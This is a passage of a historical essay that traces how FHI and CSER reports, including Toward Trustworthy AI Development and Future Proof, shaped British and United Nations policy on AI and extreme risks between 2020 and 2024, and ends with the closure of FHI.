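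Red teaming was already routine in computer security. Brundage and colleagues wanted AI developers to do more of it and to share their methods, perhaps through a professional community that worked across companies. Small developers could then benefit from the skills of experts they could not afford to hire. Red teaming can reveal flaws, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that a system is secure, since a more skilled attacker might succeed. Sharing methods could also do harm if every team learned the same techniques and missed the same flaws.

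As of 2026, the leading developers routinely attack their own models before release and publish summaries of what they found. European Union law has required such testing for the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Some testing has also taken place in public, as in August 2023, when more than 2,000 people tried to break language models from several companies at a hacking conference in Las Vegas. But outside readers of a developer's summary usually still depend on the developer's account of how hard its testers tried.

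Brundage and colleagues suggested that AI developers offer bounties to anyone who reports bias or unsafe behaviour, as software companies already did for security flaws. Unlike most software bugs, however, a biased model may have no ready fix. Badly chosen prizes could also draw people towards trivial problems, and an unclaimed prize may only mean that few people looked. Twitter ran a bias bounty in 2021, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since paid outsiders who found ways round their models' safeguards.

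Companies have little incentive to share incidents, for much the same economic reason that governments neglect existential risk. A company that admits its system went wrong suffers all the embarrassment, while its competitors get most of the benefit. Brundage and colleagues proposed that a trusted third party collect reports under a confidentiality agreement and remove the company's name before anyone else sees them. The Partnership on AI, a group of companies and charities, had begun a public database of cases, which volunteers and contractors compiled from published information. Such a database can show that an accident happened, but if it lists few accidents, that could be because systems are safe or because companies keep their accidents secret.

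European Union law now requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the authorities. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report the most serious ones to the state's emergency services office, which is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Officials will therefore learn more than they did in 2020, but rival developers, whose engineers could make the best use of the details, may still learn little.

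### Checks by software

An audit trail is a log of how developers designed and tested a system and of what the system did afterwards. Investigators can use it after an accident, as they use an aircraft's flight recorder. Brundage and colleagues asked standards bodies to specify what safety-critical AI systems must record, and to publish the requirements free of charge. The log is only useful if it records the right things and nobody can alter it. It can show that a driverless car braked too late without showing why its software misjudged the distance. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically.

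Interpretability research tries to explain how a model reaches its outputs. A good explanation has to be clear enough for a person to use and faithful to what the model does, but a clear explanation can be unfaithful. For example, a method might attribute a bank model's refusal of a loan to the applicant's debts when the model had relied on a postcode. Such a method would be worse than none, because it would lead people to trust the model when they shouldn't. Methods are also hard to test, since researchers would need to know already how the model works. As of 2026, researchers can find many recognisable concepts inside large language models, but no auditor can use these methods to certify that a model is safe.

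Brundage and colleagues also recommended techniques that protect personal data while a model learns from it. Federated learning keeps the data on each person's phone and sends out only adjustments to the model. Encrypted computation lets a computer process data that its operators cannot read. Differential privacy adds random noise so that nobody can be sure what any one person contributed.

A survey about an embarrassing habit shows how the noise works. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer yes for heads or no for tails. If 300 people out of 1,000 have the habit, about 150 of them get heads on the first toss and truthfully answer yes. About 500 people get tails on the first toss, and about 250 of them answer yes because of the second. The researcher receives about 400 yeses, subtracts the 250 expected from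 the second toss and doubles the remaining 150 to estimate that 300 people have the habit. The researcher can't tell whether any particular person's yes was truthful or came from the coin.

The results are less accurate because the coins will not fall exactly as expected, and a small survey could be badly wrong. These techniques can support a strong claim about privacy, but they provide no evidence that a model is fair or safe.

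### Checks by hardware

Some chips have a sealed area called a secure enclave, which protects data and programs even from someone who has broken into the rest of the computer. A chip can also use a secret key to sign a statement of which program it is running, so a remote customer or inspector can check. Enclaves could, for example, guarantee that a model never leaves a particular chip. In 2020 they existed mainly on ordinary processors, not on the specialised chips developers used for their largest models. In one test, using an enclave on an ordinary processor had small drawbacks. Each round of training took 12.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and the finished model was 90.8% accurate instead of 92.4%.

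Nvidia has since built similar protection into its AI chips, starting with the H100, which it announced in 2022. Researchers have sometimes broken into enclaves, so the guarantee depends on how well the chip is designed. Enclaves can also protect dangerous models.

Measuring computing power could help an auditor find work that a developer has not mentioned. Suppose a developer has 3,000 chips and reports one project, which used 1,000 of them for 100 days. Over that period the developer had 300,000 chip-days available and has accounted for 100,000. The auditor can ask what happened to the other 200,000. The chips may have been idle or serving customers, but the auditor cannot tell from the measurement whether they were used for a secret project instead.

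Measuring the computing power used in an AI project is difficult. Chips can do the same calculation at different levels of precision, and less precise calculations need less hardware, so a simple count of operations can mislead. A project may also start from a model that someone else trained, and it is unclear which project should count the computing used for that training. Brundage and colleagues therefore asked for at least one laboratory to measure the computing used in a single project in great detail and report whether others could do the same. They did not want to make such detailed accounts compulsory.

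Governments went ahead with a cruder version. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law applies to developers of models above 10²⁶. President Biden's executive order of 2023 used 10²⁶ as well, for a reporting requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025. These rules give companies a legal reason to count, and the European Commission has published guidance on how to do it. But the figures are still mostly the companies' own estimates, and no government is known to check them routinely by measuring the chips. (British researchers would suggest in 2021 that governments monitor AI progress themselves.)

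The remaining recommendation was for governments to buy computing power for universities. Academics have less financial interest in a product's success than its maker does, but they cannot test claims about a very large model without a computer that can run it. More computing power would let them repeat a company's experiments and look for hidden biases. However, the company would still not have to hand over the model, and the scheme would cost public money that could do good elsewhere. The United States began a pilot scheme in January 2024, partly with computing time donated by technology companies. Brundage and colleagues had warned against relying on such donations, because companies can withdraw them when business is bad.

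### What happens when a claim is false

Brundage and colleagues admitted that even a full set of working mechanisms would not make developers behave responsibly. The easiest claims to verify tend to be narrow, while the public usually cares about broad ones. An auditor can confirm that a chatbot refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests in a test, but can't confirm in the same way that the chatbot is good for society. A company could truthfully advertise the test result in the hope that people will infer the broader claim.

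Somebody also has to ask developers for evidence. Brundage and colleagues thought it wrong to leave this to customers, who often choose the more convenient product even when they say they value privacy. And if a check shows that a claim was false, the people harmed by the system may lack the political power to change anything. The report therefore concluded that regulation would be necessary, both to make developers produce evidence and to limit the use of AI where the means of checking it were inadequate. It did not propose a penalty for developers that fail an audit.

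## 2021: extreme risk in British and United Nations policy documents

When *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* came out in April 2020, Britain was in its first Covid-19 lockdown. The institutes had tried for years to interest officials in disasters that nobody could remember, and now everyone was living through one. Covid-19 fell far short of the institutes' definition of a global catastrophe, but the official record of Britain's preparations was more persuasive than thought experiments.

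For a decade the government had ranked pandemics among the most serious security risks, but it had planned for influenza. In its 2017 risk register it estimated that other emerging infections could cause up to 100 deaths. Opening a debate in the House of Lords (2023), Lord Arbuthnot compared that figure with the toll from Covid-19 so far, about 211,000. The influenza plan had also not included a lockdown.

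This fitted an old complaint that governments prepare for the disaster they have just had. *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach* (Ord, 2021) gave another example, volcanic ash, which officials added to the national risk assessment only in 2012, after two Icelandic eruptions, although records from the 1700s suggested that such an event was likely. Britain would repeat the mistake if Covid-19 led only to better plans for the next pandemic. This criticism of how governments assess risk is fair, but it is not evidence that an AI disaster is likely.

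In March 2021 the British government published its Integrated Review of security, defence and foreign policy, in which it promised to pay more attention to unlikely catastrophes. A resilience strategy, an AI strategy, a review of biological security and a spending review were due to follow, so researchers could aim their advice at documents that civil servants were about to write.

### A one in six chance

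*Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) gave ministers a list of things to do in the next twelve months. Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther ran the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and both had worked in government. Eight specialists, most of them at FHI or CSER, contributed to the sections on particular subjects. The report used "extreme risk" to cover both global catastrophic and existential risks. It repeated an estimate from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* that humanity has a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

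Ord broke this figure down in his FHI paper. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with human ones, at 1 in 10, and from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. He gave nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each, and natural pandemics 1 in 10,000. AI accounts for more than half of the total, and the other risks combined would come to roughly 1 in 11 without it. *Future Proof* gave only the total, so its readers could not tell how much of it depended on a kind of AI that did not exist, or that Ord thought natural pandemics, the kind of disaster that had just made officials willing to listen, contributed almost nothing.

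These numbers are one well-informed person's judgments. Ord sent an earlier version of *Three lines of defence* to a House of Lords committee. In it he called the numbers "rough personal estimates", warned that other experts would differ, and wrote that he had estimated the one in six. In the version FHI published, he left out the warning and wrote that he had calculated the one in six, though the table's caption still said "rough estimates". An official could easily have taken the later wording to mean that the figure came from a model.

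### The requests in *Future Proof*

Ord and colleagues used traffic-light colours to rate how much attention the government already gave each subject. Green meant that the subject was an extensive focus of policy, and red meant that the government almost entirely neglected it. They left out detailed proposals on climate change and nuclear weapons, which already got more attention. They gave a cost for each measure where they could.

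| Subject | Existing attention | Measures with a price |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Amber | Tracking AI progress, £600,000 a year; technical experts in government, £1.5 million; lifelong testing of systems, £200,000 |
| Biosecurity | Amber to red | One body responsible for all biological threats, £1 million a year; a leadership council and liaison officer, £1 million; a prize for better diagnosis, £3 million once |
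| Risk management | Amber | The "three lines of defence", £8.3 million a year; a safety authority for defence software, £5 million; a team to test the government's plans, £800,000 |
| Research | Green to amber | Free computing power for AI safety and other socially useful work, £35 million a year |

The annual costs total £53.4 million, though this seems to count some AI and biosecurity measures twice, because the £8.3 million for risk management includes money to start them. The forecast for the government's 2020–21 deficit had risen by £339 billion during the pandemic, more than 6,000 times as much. This comparison favours the measures because it leaves out how much they would reduce any risk, which Ord and colleagues did not estimate.

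The section on AI divided the dangers into misuse, accidents and structural harms, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power in a few companies. It added that a human-level AI with the wrong objectives would be an extreme risk. Ord and colleagues handled the evidence on timing carelessly, writing that "hundreds of scientists" had given a median date of 2040 for human-level AI without naming the survey. The date matches the one in Müller and Bostrom's smaller survey, where it marked only an even chance of human-level AI.

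None of the five AI measures depended on that date, and two of them cost nothing. The government could promise to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons and press other countries to do the same, and the Ministry of Defence could change its definition of an autonomous weapon. The ministry counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no weapon in development could do. A ministry using that definition could buy a drone that chose its own targets and still truthfully say that it owned no autonomous weapons.

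The most original biosecurity proposal was a prize for software to support clinical metagenomics, in which a laboratory sequences all the genetic material in a patient's sample and compares it with a database of known pathogens. The prize would go to the first group whose software could turn the raw data into results a doctor might use. At about £100 a sample, hospitals could use the method on patients whom ordinary tests had failed to diagnose. Used on the first Covid-19 patients, it would have shown a new virus whose closest match was SARS. Ord and colleagues also wanted companies to screen every order for synthetic DNA, as FHI had suggested in 2014.

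Ord and colleagues' proposals on risk management included a new treaty on risks to the future of humanity and a change to the way the Treasury values the future. The Treasury discounted future benefits at 3.5% a year, so £100 in 30 years counted as about £36 today. Half a percentage point of that rate was for "pure time preference", the kind of impatience that Nicholas Stern had rejected in his study of climate change. Ord and colleagues wanted to cut this part to zero. That alone would have raised the £36 to only about £41, so they also wanted the whole rate to fall faster over long periods.

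They proposed funding research on four problems in AI safety: interpretability, alignment, robustness and assurance. Alignment means getting a system to learn the goals its designers intend, and robustness means that it keeps working in unfamiliar conditions or under attack. Assurance means providing evidence that a system is robust before anyone relies on it in a dangerous setting. They gave no budget for this research. The £35 million for computing power revived a request from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*.

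Seven people endorsed the report in its opening pages, five of them sitting in Parliament. They included the Liberal Democrat MP Wera Hobhouse and peers from both main parties. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative member of Parliament's joint committee on national security, wrote that many of the changes would cost "a rounding error in any Spending Review". The report had wider political support than any earlier one from these institutes had shown, but some of it came from people with ties to CSER. Martin Rees had co-founded the centre, and Des Browne was a visiting researcher there.

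### Three lines of defence

The largest item in the risk management budget paid for a system that Ord described role by role in his FHI paper. Banks and other companies use the same basic arrangement, in which the people who run a business manage its risks, a separate office checks that they do, and independent auditors check both.

The first line would be eight small units inside government departments, with 24 civil servants in total. They would cover AI, biological threats, extreme climate change, defence and cybersecurity, the electricity grid, research, the government's own risk management and international work. The AI unit would have three people in the business department and cost £260,000 a year. Ord wanted the units to belong fully to their departments so that ministers would treat the risks as their own.

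The second line would be a Chief Risk Officer on a salary of £120,000, with an office of ten staff. The officer would decide which minister was responsible for each risk, check departments' plans and assess how vulnerable the country was. Ord wanted someone senior who cared more about extreme risks than about the latest emergency or their own promotion. The third line would be a National Extreme Risks Institute outside government, with 13 staff, which would audit this work and recommend improvements.

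If researchers showed that new AI systems could help attackers shut down power stations, the AI unit would find out how quickly the systems were improving and the grid unit would draft a plan. The Chief Risk Officer would make one minister responsible for the plan, and would send it back if it relied on equipment that nobody had bought. The institute would then test the plan and report whether it was likely to work. Without such a system, each department might reasonably think another was dealing with the problem.

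The whole structure would employ 48 people and cost about £4.1 million a year, with a similar sum for its first projects. A minister could agree with the 2014 chapter's general call for horizon scanning and do nothing, but Ord's paper gave a minister jobs to advertise. (The precision was not perfect. In costing a scheme to recruit AI experts, the paper seems to have swapped the prices of two civil service grades, which made the scheme look about £45,000 dearer than it was.)

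The design had more serious problems. A Chief Risk Officer would be an official who could hold ministers to account, which reverses the usual relationship. The officer would also carry out the institute's recommendations and report to a committee chaired by the institute's head, so the institute would partly be auditing the results of its own advice.

The field also offered to supply much of the new system. Ord told the Lords committee that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million, and that about 20 experts were interested in leading or working in the new bodies. This made the proposal easier to carry out but gave the government a reason for caution. Few people outside the institutes had studied extreme risks, so the new auditors might well have shared their colleagues' assumptions about which risks mattered.

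### Evidence to the Lords

The House of Lords had appointed its Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning in October 2020, with Lord Arbuthnot as chair. The committee, which received Ord's proposal, included Rees, a founder of CSER, and Browne, a visiting researcher there. Browne declared his post when he questioned witnesses.

SJ Beard of CSER and Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence appeared together before a House of Lords committee on 13 January 2021. In the transcript, *Risk Assessment and Risk Planning* (2021), Beard criticised the classified assessment behind the National Risk Register for covering only the immediate future and for treating risks as isolated events, with plenty of attention to attacks and very little to weaknesses that run through a whole system. Beard added that outside researchers could not check the assessment as they would check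 one another's work, because it was secret.

Beard thought the government's biosecurity strategy had already taken a better approach to disease. It recommended general defences, such as stocks of protective equipment and more laboratory capacity, which would help against many pathogens. But the national risk assessment had singled out influenza, and policy followed the assessment.

Cave argued that AI should not be listed as a risk alongside flooding. He asked the peers to imagine a committee considering the steam engine 200 years earlier. It might have worried about exploding boilers and missed the growth of industrial cities, a new working class and mechanised warfare. He proposed starting with a few outcomes that everyone wants to avoid, such as civil unrest or the collapse of essential services, and asking how AI could make each more likely. An official in the energy department would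 then have to think about AI even though no "AI disaster" was on the department's list.

This advice was useful, but it was very different from *The Precipice*. Neither witness argued that people might lose control of a superintelligence, and Cave told the peers that contemporary AI was much closer to what people used to call big data than to the Terminator. In his written evidence, however, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 in 10. The peers could have formed two quite different ideas of what Oxford and Cambridge were worried about.

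CSER also sent its own submission, *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, in which Avin, Sundaram and colleagues suggested analysing any extreme risk by asking which essential system would fail, how the failure would spread round the world and why people might not stop it. In a pandemic, for example, the virus attacks the human body, spreads through transport and human contact, and becomes a catastrophe if health services fail to contain it. The researchers also asked for regulation, auditing and academic research to hold the developers of new technology accountable.

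### The committee's report and the government's reply

The House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* on 3 December 2021, after receiving 99 written submissions and hearing 85 witnesses. The report concluded that the official risk assessment was biased against unlikely but severe risks, and that much of the secrecy around it was unnecessary. The report's main proposal for governing risk resembled Ord's, with some simplifications.

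| | Ord's proposal | The committee, December 2021 | The government, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management in departments | Eight new units | No new units in its proposal on governance | Better training and a head of the risk management profession |
| Chief Risk Officer | A senior official with ten staff | The head of an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience | "Further consideration" after two reviews |
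| Independent audit | A separate institute | The same new office, with a council of expert advisers | Stronger checks within existing structures |

The committee's recommendation of a Chief Risk Officer did not necessarily come from Ord, although it had his evidence and used the title he had adopted. Many companies have a chief risk officer, and in the version the committee received, Ord had called the post "Deputy National Security Advisor". In the passage leading up to the recommendation, the committee quoted other people who wanted an independent body, including the statistician David Spiegelhalter and the former minister Oliver Letwin. Letwin had endorsed *Future Proof*, but he had also written his own book about the failure of essential systems.

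Other traces of FHI's and CSER's work are clearer. The committee quoted Cassidy Nelson of FHI on the rapid progress of technologies for making biological weapons. Its definition of extreme risk includes "significant loss of life, loss of value", almost the same words as CSER's "significant loss of life or value", but it dropped the condition that the harm must be global, so a purely national disaster could count. The committee had taken evidence on AI as a case study, but none of the eleven boxes in its report was about AI, although they included a volcanic eruption and a damaged reservoir.

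Rees probably mattered more than any single submission. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), the minister Baroness Neville-Rolfe described the report as "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" by him. He could raise CSER's subject in meetings, question witnesses about it and help settle the final text.

The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), published in March, agreed with "the spirit" of the report, accepted many recommendations and rejected two. Ministers had already set up a new subcommittee to oversee resilience, and they promised to update the Biological Security Strategy. They wanted to wait for a review of crisis management and for the public inquiry into Covid-19 before deciding on the Chief Risk Officer. They feared that a new post might make the people already responsible for each risk less accountable.

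That concern was reasonable, because a department may pay less attention to risk once someone else is responsible for it. But the Covid-19 inquiry did not begin public hearings until June 2023, so waiting for it meant a long delay. The House of Lords had also disbanded the committee when its report came out, so its members could no longer summon ministers.

### CSER's answer on national resilience

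In July 2021 the government asked the public for evidence on its planned National Resilience Strategy. According to CSER's September reply, *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021), the consultation document recognised existential risks as a category but suggested that it might not be practicable for the government to plan for the "statistically unlikely" ones. It named CSER and FHI among the organisations that would monitor these risks and report any change in their likelihood.

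Officials now knew who the institutes were, but proposed to leave the problem with them rather than take it on themselves. Maas and colleagues sensibly asked what the government would do if they reported that a risk had risen, since a warning is of little use if the people who receive it have no plan. It was also unwise to give a permanent public duty to small, grant-funded bodies, as the closure of FHI less than three years later showed.

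Maas and colleagues also rejected the argument that extreme risks are too unlikely to prepare for. The chance of a large asteroid strike in the next century is perhaps one in a million, yet the American and European space agencies prepare for one. Other risks are small each year but add up. They cited models in which the annual chance of nuclear war was as high as 1.17%. If that rate stayed constant, a child born in 2021 would have a nearly 60% chance of experiencing a nuclear war. Because the rate is at the upper end, this calculation is more useful as an illustration of how annual risks add up than as a forecast.

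The AI recommendations largely repeated earlier proposals. Under them, the government would help developers make claims about their systems that others could check, as researchers had suggested in 2020, and change its definition of autonomous weapons, as *Future Proof* had recommended. It would also start measuring AI progress itself.

### Measuring AI progress

Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark had argued for this in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, published in August 2021. Whittlestone had contributed to the AI section of *Future Proof*, and Clark, by then at Anthropic, had also helped with that report. Their starting point was that governments usually learned about AI by calling experts to a meeting. In Maas and colleagues' summary, this was too slow and informal, and governments might not learn of a new capability until it had done harm.

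They proposed that governments measure two things. The first was AI already in use. Officials, or researchers working for them, would test systems for harmful faults and develop ways to measure wider effects on society. The US standards agency NIST had already tested commercial facial recognition programs, and in 2019 it found that many produced more false matches for some racial groups than for others. Legislators could use such results without having to trust the manufacturers or their critics.

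The second was progress in research. Analysts could count publications on a technique, follow scores on standard tests and watch which programs developers shared. A government worried about fake voices could track how much recorded speech a program needed to copy someone's voice, how often it fooled listeners and what it cost to run. If the recording needed fell from an hour to ten seconds, banks would have some warning that they should stop identifying customers by voice.

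The main attraction of continuous measurement was that regulators who learn of a problem early can intervene more mildly. They can issue guidance or fund a defence, whereas regulators who learn of it from a scandal may have to choose between a ban and doing nothing. Continuous measurement also improved on the horizon scanning that Beckstead and Ord had requested in 2014, because it produced numbers that officials could compare from year to year.

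Those numbers could still be misleading. A developer can train a system to do well on a particular test without making it much more useful, and published research reveals little about a model that a company keeps secret. Staffing was another difficulty. Ord had budgeted £95,000 for each of six experts in a monitoring body, including office costs. That meant salaries of roughly £59,000, and AI companies paid far more. The Cabinet Office admitted that private-sector pay already made it hard to recruit digital specialists for its new National Situation Centre.

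### One sentence in the National AI Strategy

On 22 September 2021 the British government published its National AI Strategy. It was mostly about investment, skills and regulation, but in it the government said it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Three years earlier, the Lords committee on AI had been less concerned about the prospect of superintelligent machines than about more mundane risks.

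Under the strategy, the Office for AI, a small unit shared by two departments, would coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI safety and risks. This work would consider the technical expertise available in government and the value of research infrastructure. The government also promised to monitor AI progress more precisely and promptly. The strategy gave this work no separate budget or deadline, and it set no warning sign that would oblige ministers to act. It also made clear that the government's first concern was the effect of existing systems.

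Nobody has published an account of who proposed the sentence or who argued for keeping it. The circumstances suggest that the institutes influenced it. *Future Proof* had recommended that the coming AI strategy take account of extreme risks, and had asked for better monitoring and more technical experts. Ord had advised both the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office. But by 2021 AI companies and university researchers also talked about alignment, so a civil servant could have learned the term elsewhere.

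Maas and colleagues welcomed the sentence, and were also encouraged that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, had quoted Ord at the United Nations on the same day. Johnson repeated Ord's comparison of humanity to a reckless adolescent, old enough to get into serious trouble. His speech was about climate change, so it is better evidence that Ord's book had reached Downing Street than that Johnson was worried about AI.

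### *Our Common Agenda*

Twelve days earlier António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had published *Our Common Agenda*, his plan for international cooperation. In it he called for an effort to define and identify "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks". In 2017 the Global Priorities Project had told Finland's diplomats that simply getting the UN to mention human extinction would be progress.

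Guterres also proposed a report on foresight and global risks every five years, a special envoy for future generations and an emergency platform. The platform would be a set of agreed procedures for bringing together governments, UN agencies and others in a major crisis, whatever its cause. Covid-19 clearly had a large influence on this proposal. None of these measures was specific to dangerous AI. On AI, he mainly proposed regulating it in line with shared values, as part of a new digital agreement, and agreeing limits on autonomous weapons. He could commission a report himself, but most of the larger changes needed the support of member states, which took up parts of the plan at a summit in 2024.

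It is clearer why Our Common Agenda was written than how it came to include existential risk. In September 2020, for the UN's 75th anniversary, member states asked Guterres to report within a year on how to meet present and future challenges, and the UN then consulted widely. Ord could have introduced the idea, since he had advised the UN and written a short essay on existential risk for its 2020 Human Development Report. The proposals for a risk report and an envoy also resemble ideas that the institutes had discussed for years. But other campaigners had long wanted a UN representative for future generations, and after 18 months of Covid-19 the secretary-general hardly needed advice from philosophers to see that the world was badly prepared.

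## How far later government action can be traced to the reports

In most cases where the Oxford and Cambridge reports are said to have influenced policy, researchers asked for something and a government later did something similar, but no public document shows whether the request led to the action. For example, the words "existential risks" in Guterres's plan may have come from Ord, who had advised the UN, or from someone else.

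Some kinds of evidence are much better than others. If a government commissioned a report, it wanted one. If it adopted a recommendation and named the report as its source, the report probably made a difference. A citation alone shows that someone read at least part of the report. An invitation to testify shows that a committee was willing to listen, and a job offer shows that a department valued the author, perhaps for different work. The weakest evidence is that a government later did something similar to what a report recommended.

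| Evidence, from strong to weak | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A government commissions the text | Walport's evidence volume of 2014; Finland's report of 2017 | Whether anyone acted on it |
| It adopts a recommendation and cites the source | No known case by a government; the Commons science committee came close in 2016 | Whether it would have done the same anyway |
| It only cites the text | A footnote in the Lords report on AI of 2018 | Whether the citation affected any decision |
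| It takes testimony | Beard and Cave before the Lords in 2021 | Whether anyone changed their mind |
| It hires the author | Jade Leung in 2023 | Whether the reports had anything to do with it |
| It later does something similar | AI in the National Risk Register in 2023 | Almost everything |

This ranking is by how certain the connection is, not by how much changed. Finland's foreign ministry paid for a report and changed no known policy as a result, while one well-placed adviser might change a great deal and leave no record. No government adopted a recommendation and credited the report it came from, but this is only weak evidence against influence, because civil servants seldom name their sources.

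### Cambridge's case for the funding assessors

British funding bodies periodically assess the research of every university through the Research Excellence Framework (REF). In the 2021 round, a quarter of each department's score depended on the effects of its research outside universities, which departments described in short case studies. The funding bodies use the scores to help decide how to share out about £2 billion a year, so departments have good reason to claim as much influence as the assessors will accept. The assessors can ask for evidence, which discourages departments from inventing effects, but departments can still interpret that evidence generously.

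Cambridge's philosophers submitted a case study about CSER. In it, the university credited CSER's "research and lobbying activity" with persuading officials and AI companies across the world to take existential risk more seriously and act against it. The university makes the same claim in a summary for the public but leaves out the word "lobbying".

Cambridge listed twelve supporting items, two more than the form's suggested maximum. Six are testimonials, several of them from people with close ties to CSER. One is from the vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a post held by Des Browne, who was also a visiting researcher at CSER. Another is from a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which CSER co-founder Jaan Tallinn had helped to start.

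The best-supported claim is that CSER's research led to the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations. In 2018 Natalie Jones, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, and her co-authors recommended such a group in an academic paper. CSER researchers then set it up with MPs and peers, and the centre ran its secretariat for the first year. The group's coordinator wrote that it would not exist without CSER's research, and there is no reason to doubt this. But the researchers largely carried out their own recommendation, and a few willing politicians are enough to form an all-party group. CSER also advised on a Future Generations Bill, which would have required more of ministers but has not become law. The bill's sponsor, Lord Bird, confirmed that it would not exist without the centre.

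The evidence is weaker for claims that are closer to government decisions. Cambridge said that CSER had "a significant influence" on the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI. To support this, it provided a copy of CSER's advice, which proves only that CSER sent it. To test this claim, an assessor would need to compare drafts of the white paper from before and after the advice arrived.

To show that governments had used *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Cambridge pointed to two footnotes. One is in the 2018 Lords report, and the other is in a paper on AI standards from a partnership between officials and companies, led by the US Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The second footnote is useful evidence that *The Malicious Use* reached people around the American government, but it doesn't show that they acted on it.

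Cambridge also claimed that OpenAI had delayed publishing some results in 2019 "in accordance with the CSER recommendation". Three of the people who signed OpenAI's announcement about GPT-2 had helped write that recommendation, but the claim makes it sound as if Cambridge persuaded the company from outside. The supporting testimonial comes from the Partnership on AI, which later worked with CSER on publication norms, rather than from OpenAI.

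Cambridge said that CSER had inspired Finland to commission its 2017 report, and cited a testimonial from a professor of international relations at Tampere University. The professor was probably Hiski Haukkala, a former foreign policy adviser to the Finnish president, whose visit CSER recorded in a progress report covering late 2019. If so, he could well have known how the foreign ministry came to commission the report, and the claim may be stronger than it looks.

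However, Oxford's researchers wrote most of that report, and Sandberg includes both it and the malicious use report in his account of FHI's work. Each institute can fairly say that it contributed, but adding their lists of achievements together would count several twice.

### CSER's advice to its own staff

Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes were more candid about how hard it is to know whether advice has worked. In *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, a guide for researchers at CSER and similar centres, they warned that officials may never use the advice, that researchers sometimes cannot track its effects or claim credit, and that many useful conversations have no traceable outcome. In their checklist, they rightly asked researchers to consider what would have happened without their involvement. Cambridge's case study hardly addresses this question, apart from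 the testimonials about the parliamentary group and the bill.

The guide also defines success very broadly, with indicators of policy impact that range from learning a new skill to creating a bill in Parliament, so a project can easily meet at least one. CSER's progress report listed a researcher's attendance at an anniversary reception in Whitehall under "Impact". Such events can matter, since people give advice to officials they have met, but a list of them measures effort rather than influence on policy.

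Rios Rojas and colleagues noted that funders increasingly want to see impact, so the pressure to claim impact does not come only from the REF. They listed the establishment of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation among the achievements that research advice can lead to, though that idea had several possible sources. They also advised saying clearly when a number is an estimate, so that officials do not mistake it for the result of quantitative analysis. Following this advice would have improved Ord's paper on the three lines of defence.

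### The closure of FHI

Sandberg wrote in his history of FHI that the institute tried to find neglected subjects, show that researchers could make progress on them, and then hand them over to others. In 2021 its Centre for the Governance of AI left the university to become an independent organisation. Sandberg also reported that several junior researchers had gone on secondment to government to advise on technology policy, and that the Paymaster General, a minister in the Cabinet Office, had mentioned *Future Proof* favourably in a speech.

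FHI had plenty of money but little support within Oxford. In 2018 it won a grant of £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. The donation was then the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, but much of it remained unspent because the faculty limited hiring and then, in 2020, froze both hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blamed the university's bureaucracy, but admitted that FHI had neglected university politics and had sometimes badly misjudged how colleagues would take its messages. This account comes from the institute, and the faculty's might differ.

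FHI closed less than six months after Britain hosted the world's first summit on AI safety, just when governments had become most interested in its subject. By then, many of the people it had trained worked elsewhere. If they carried its ideas into companies and ministries, FHI may have had considerable influence that no footnote would record, though this kind of influence is also the easiest to claim because nobody can check it.

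### The risk register and the chief risk officer

In August 2023 AI appeared in the National Risk Register as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually weakens the economy or security, rather than a sudden emergency. This partly solved the problem of the register's short time horizon, because the government did not have to assess a chronic risk over only a few years or give it a probability.

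FHI had asked for risk registers with suitable timescales in 2014, and witnesses from both universities had criticised the national risk assessment in evidence to the Lords in 2021. The new entry fits those requests in form but much less well in content. Its examples were disinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness, whereas Ord's 1 in 10 estimate was for an existential catastrophe from AI. The government had also asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its method, and the new edition came out eight months after ChatGPT, so either may have influenced the entry. The register is therefore only a loose example of a government later doing something similar.

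The proposal for a chief risk officer is easier to trace. Ord proposed the post, the Lords committee recommended it, and ministers said they would think about it. In December 2022 the government published a Resilience Framework that instead created a head of resilience to set guidance and encourage good practice. This official sits inside the Cabinet Office and has less power than Ord wanted and less independence than the committee wanted. The government had to reply to the committee in public, so it probably had the recommendation in mind when it created the weaker post.

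In July 2024 the Covid-19 inquiry recommended an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness. The inquiry could compel evidence, and it was investigating a disaster that had killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. If ministers ever create such a body, they will almost certainly be responding to the inquiry.

### The Taskforce and the people it hired

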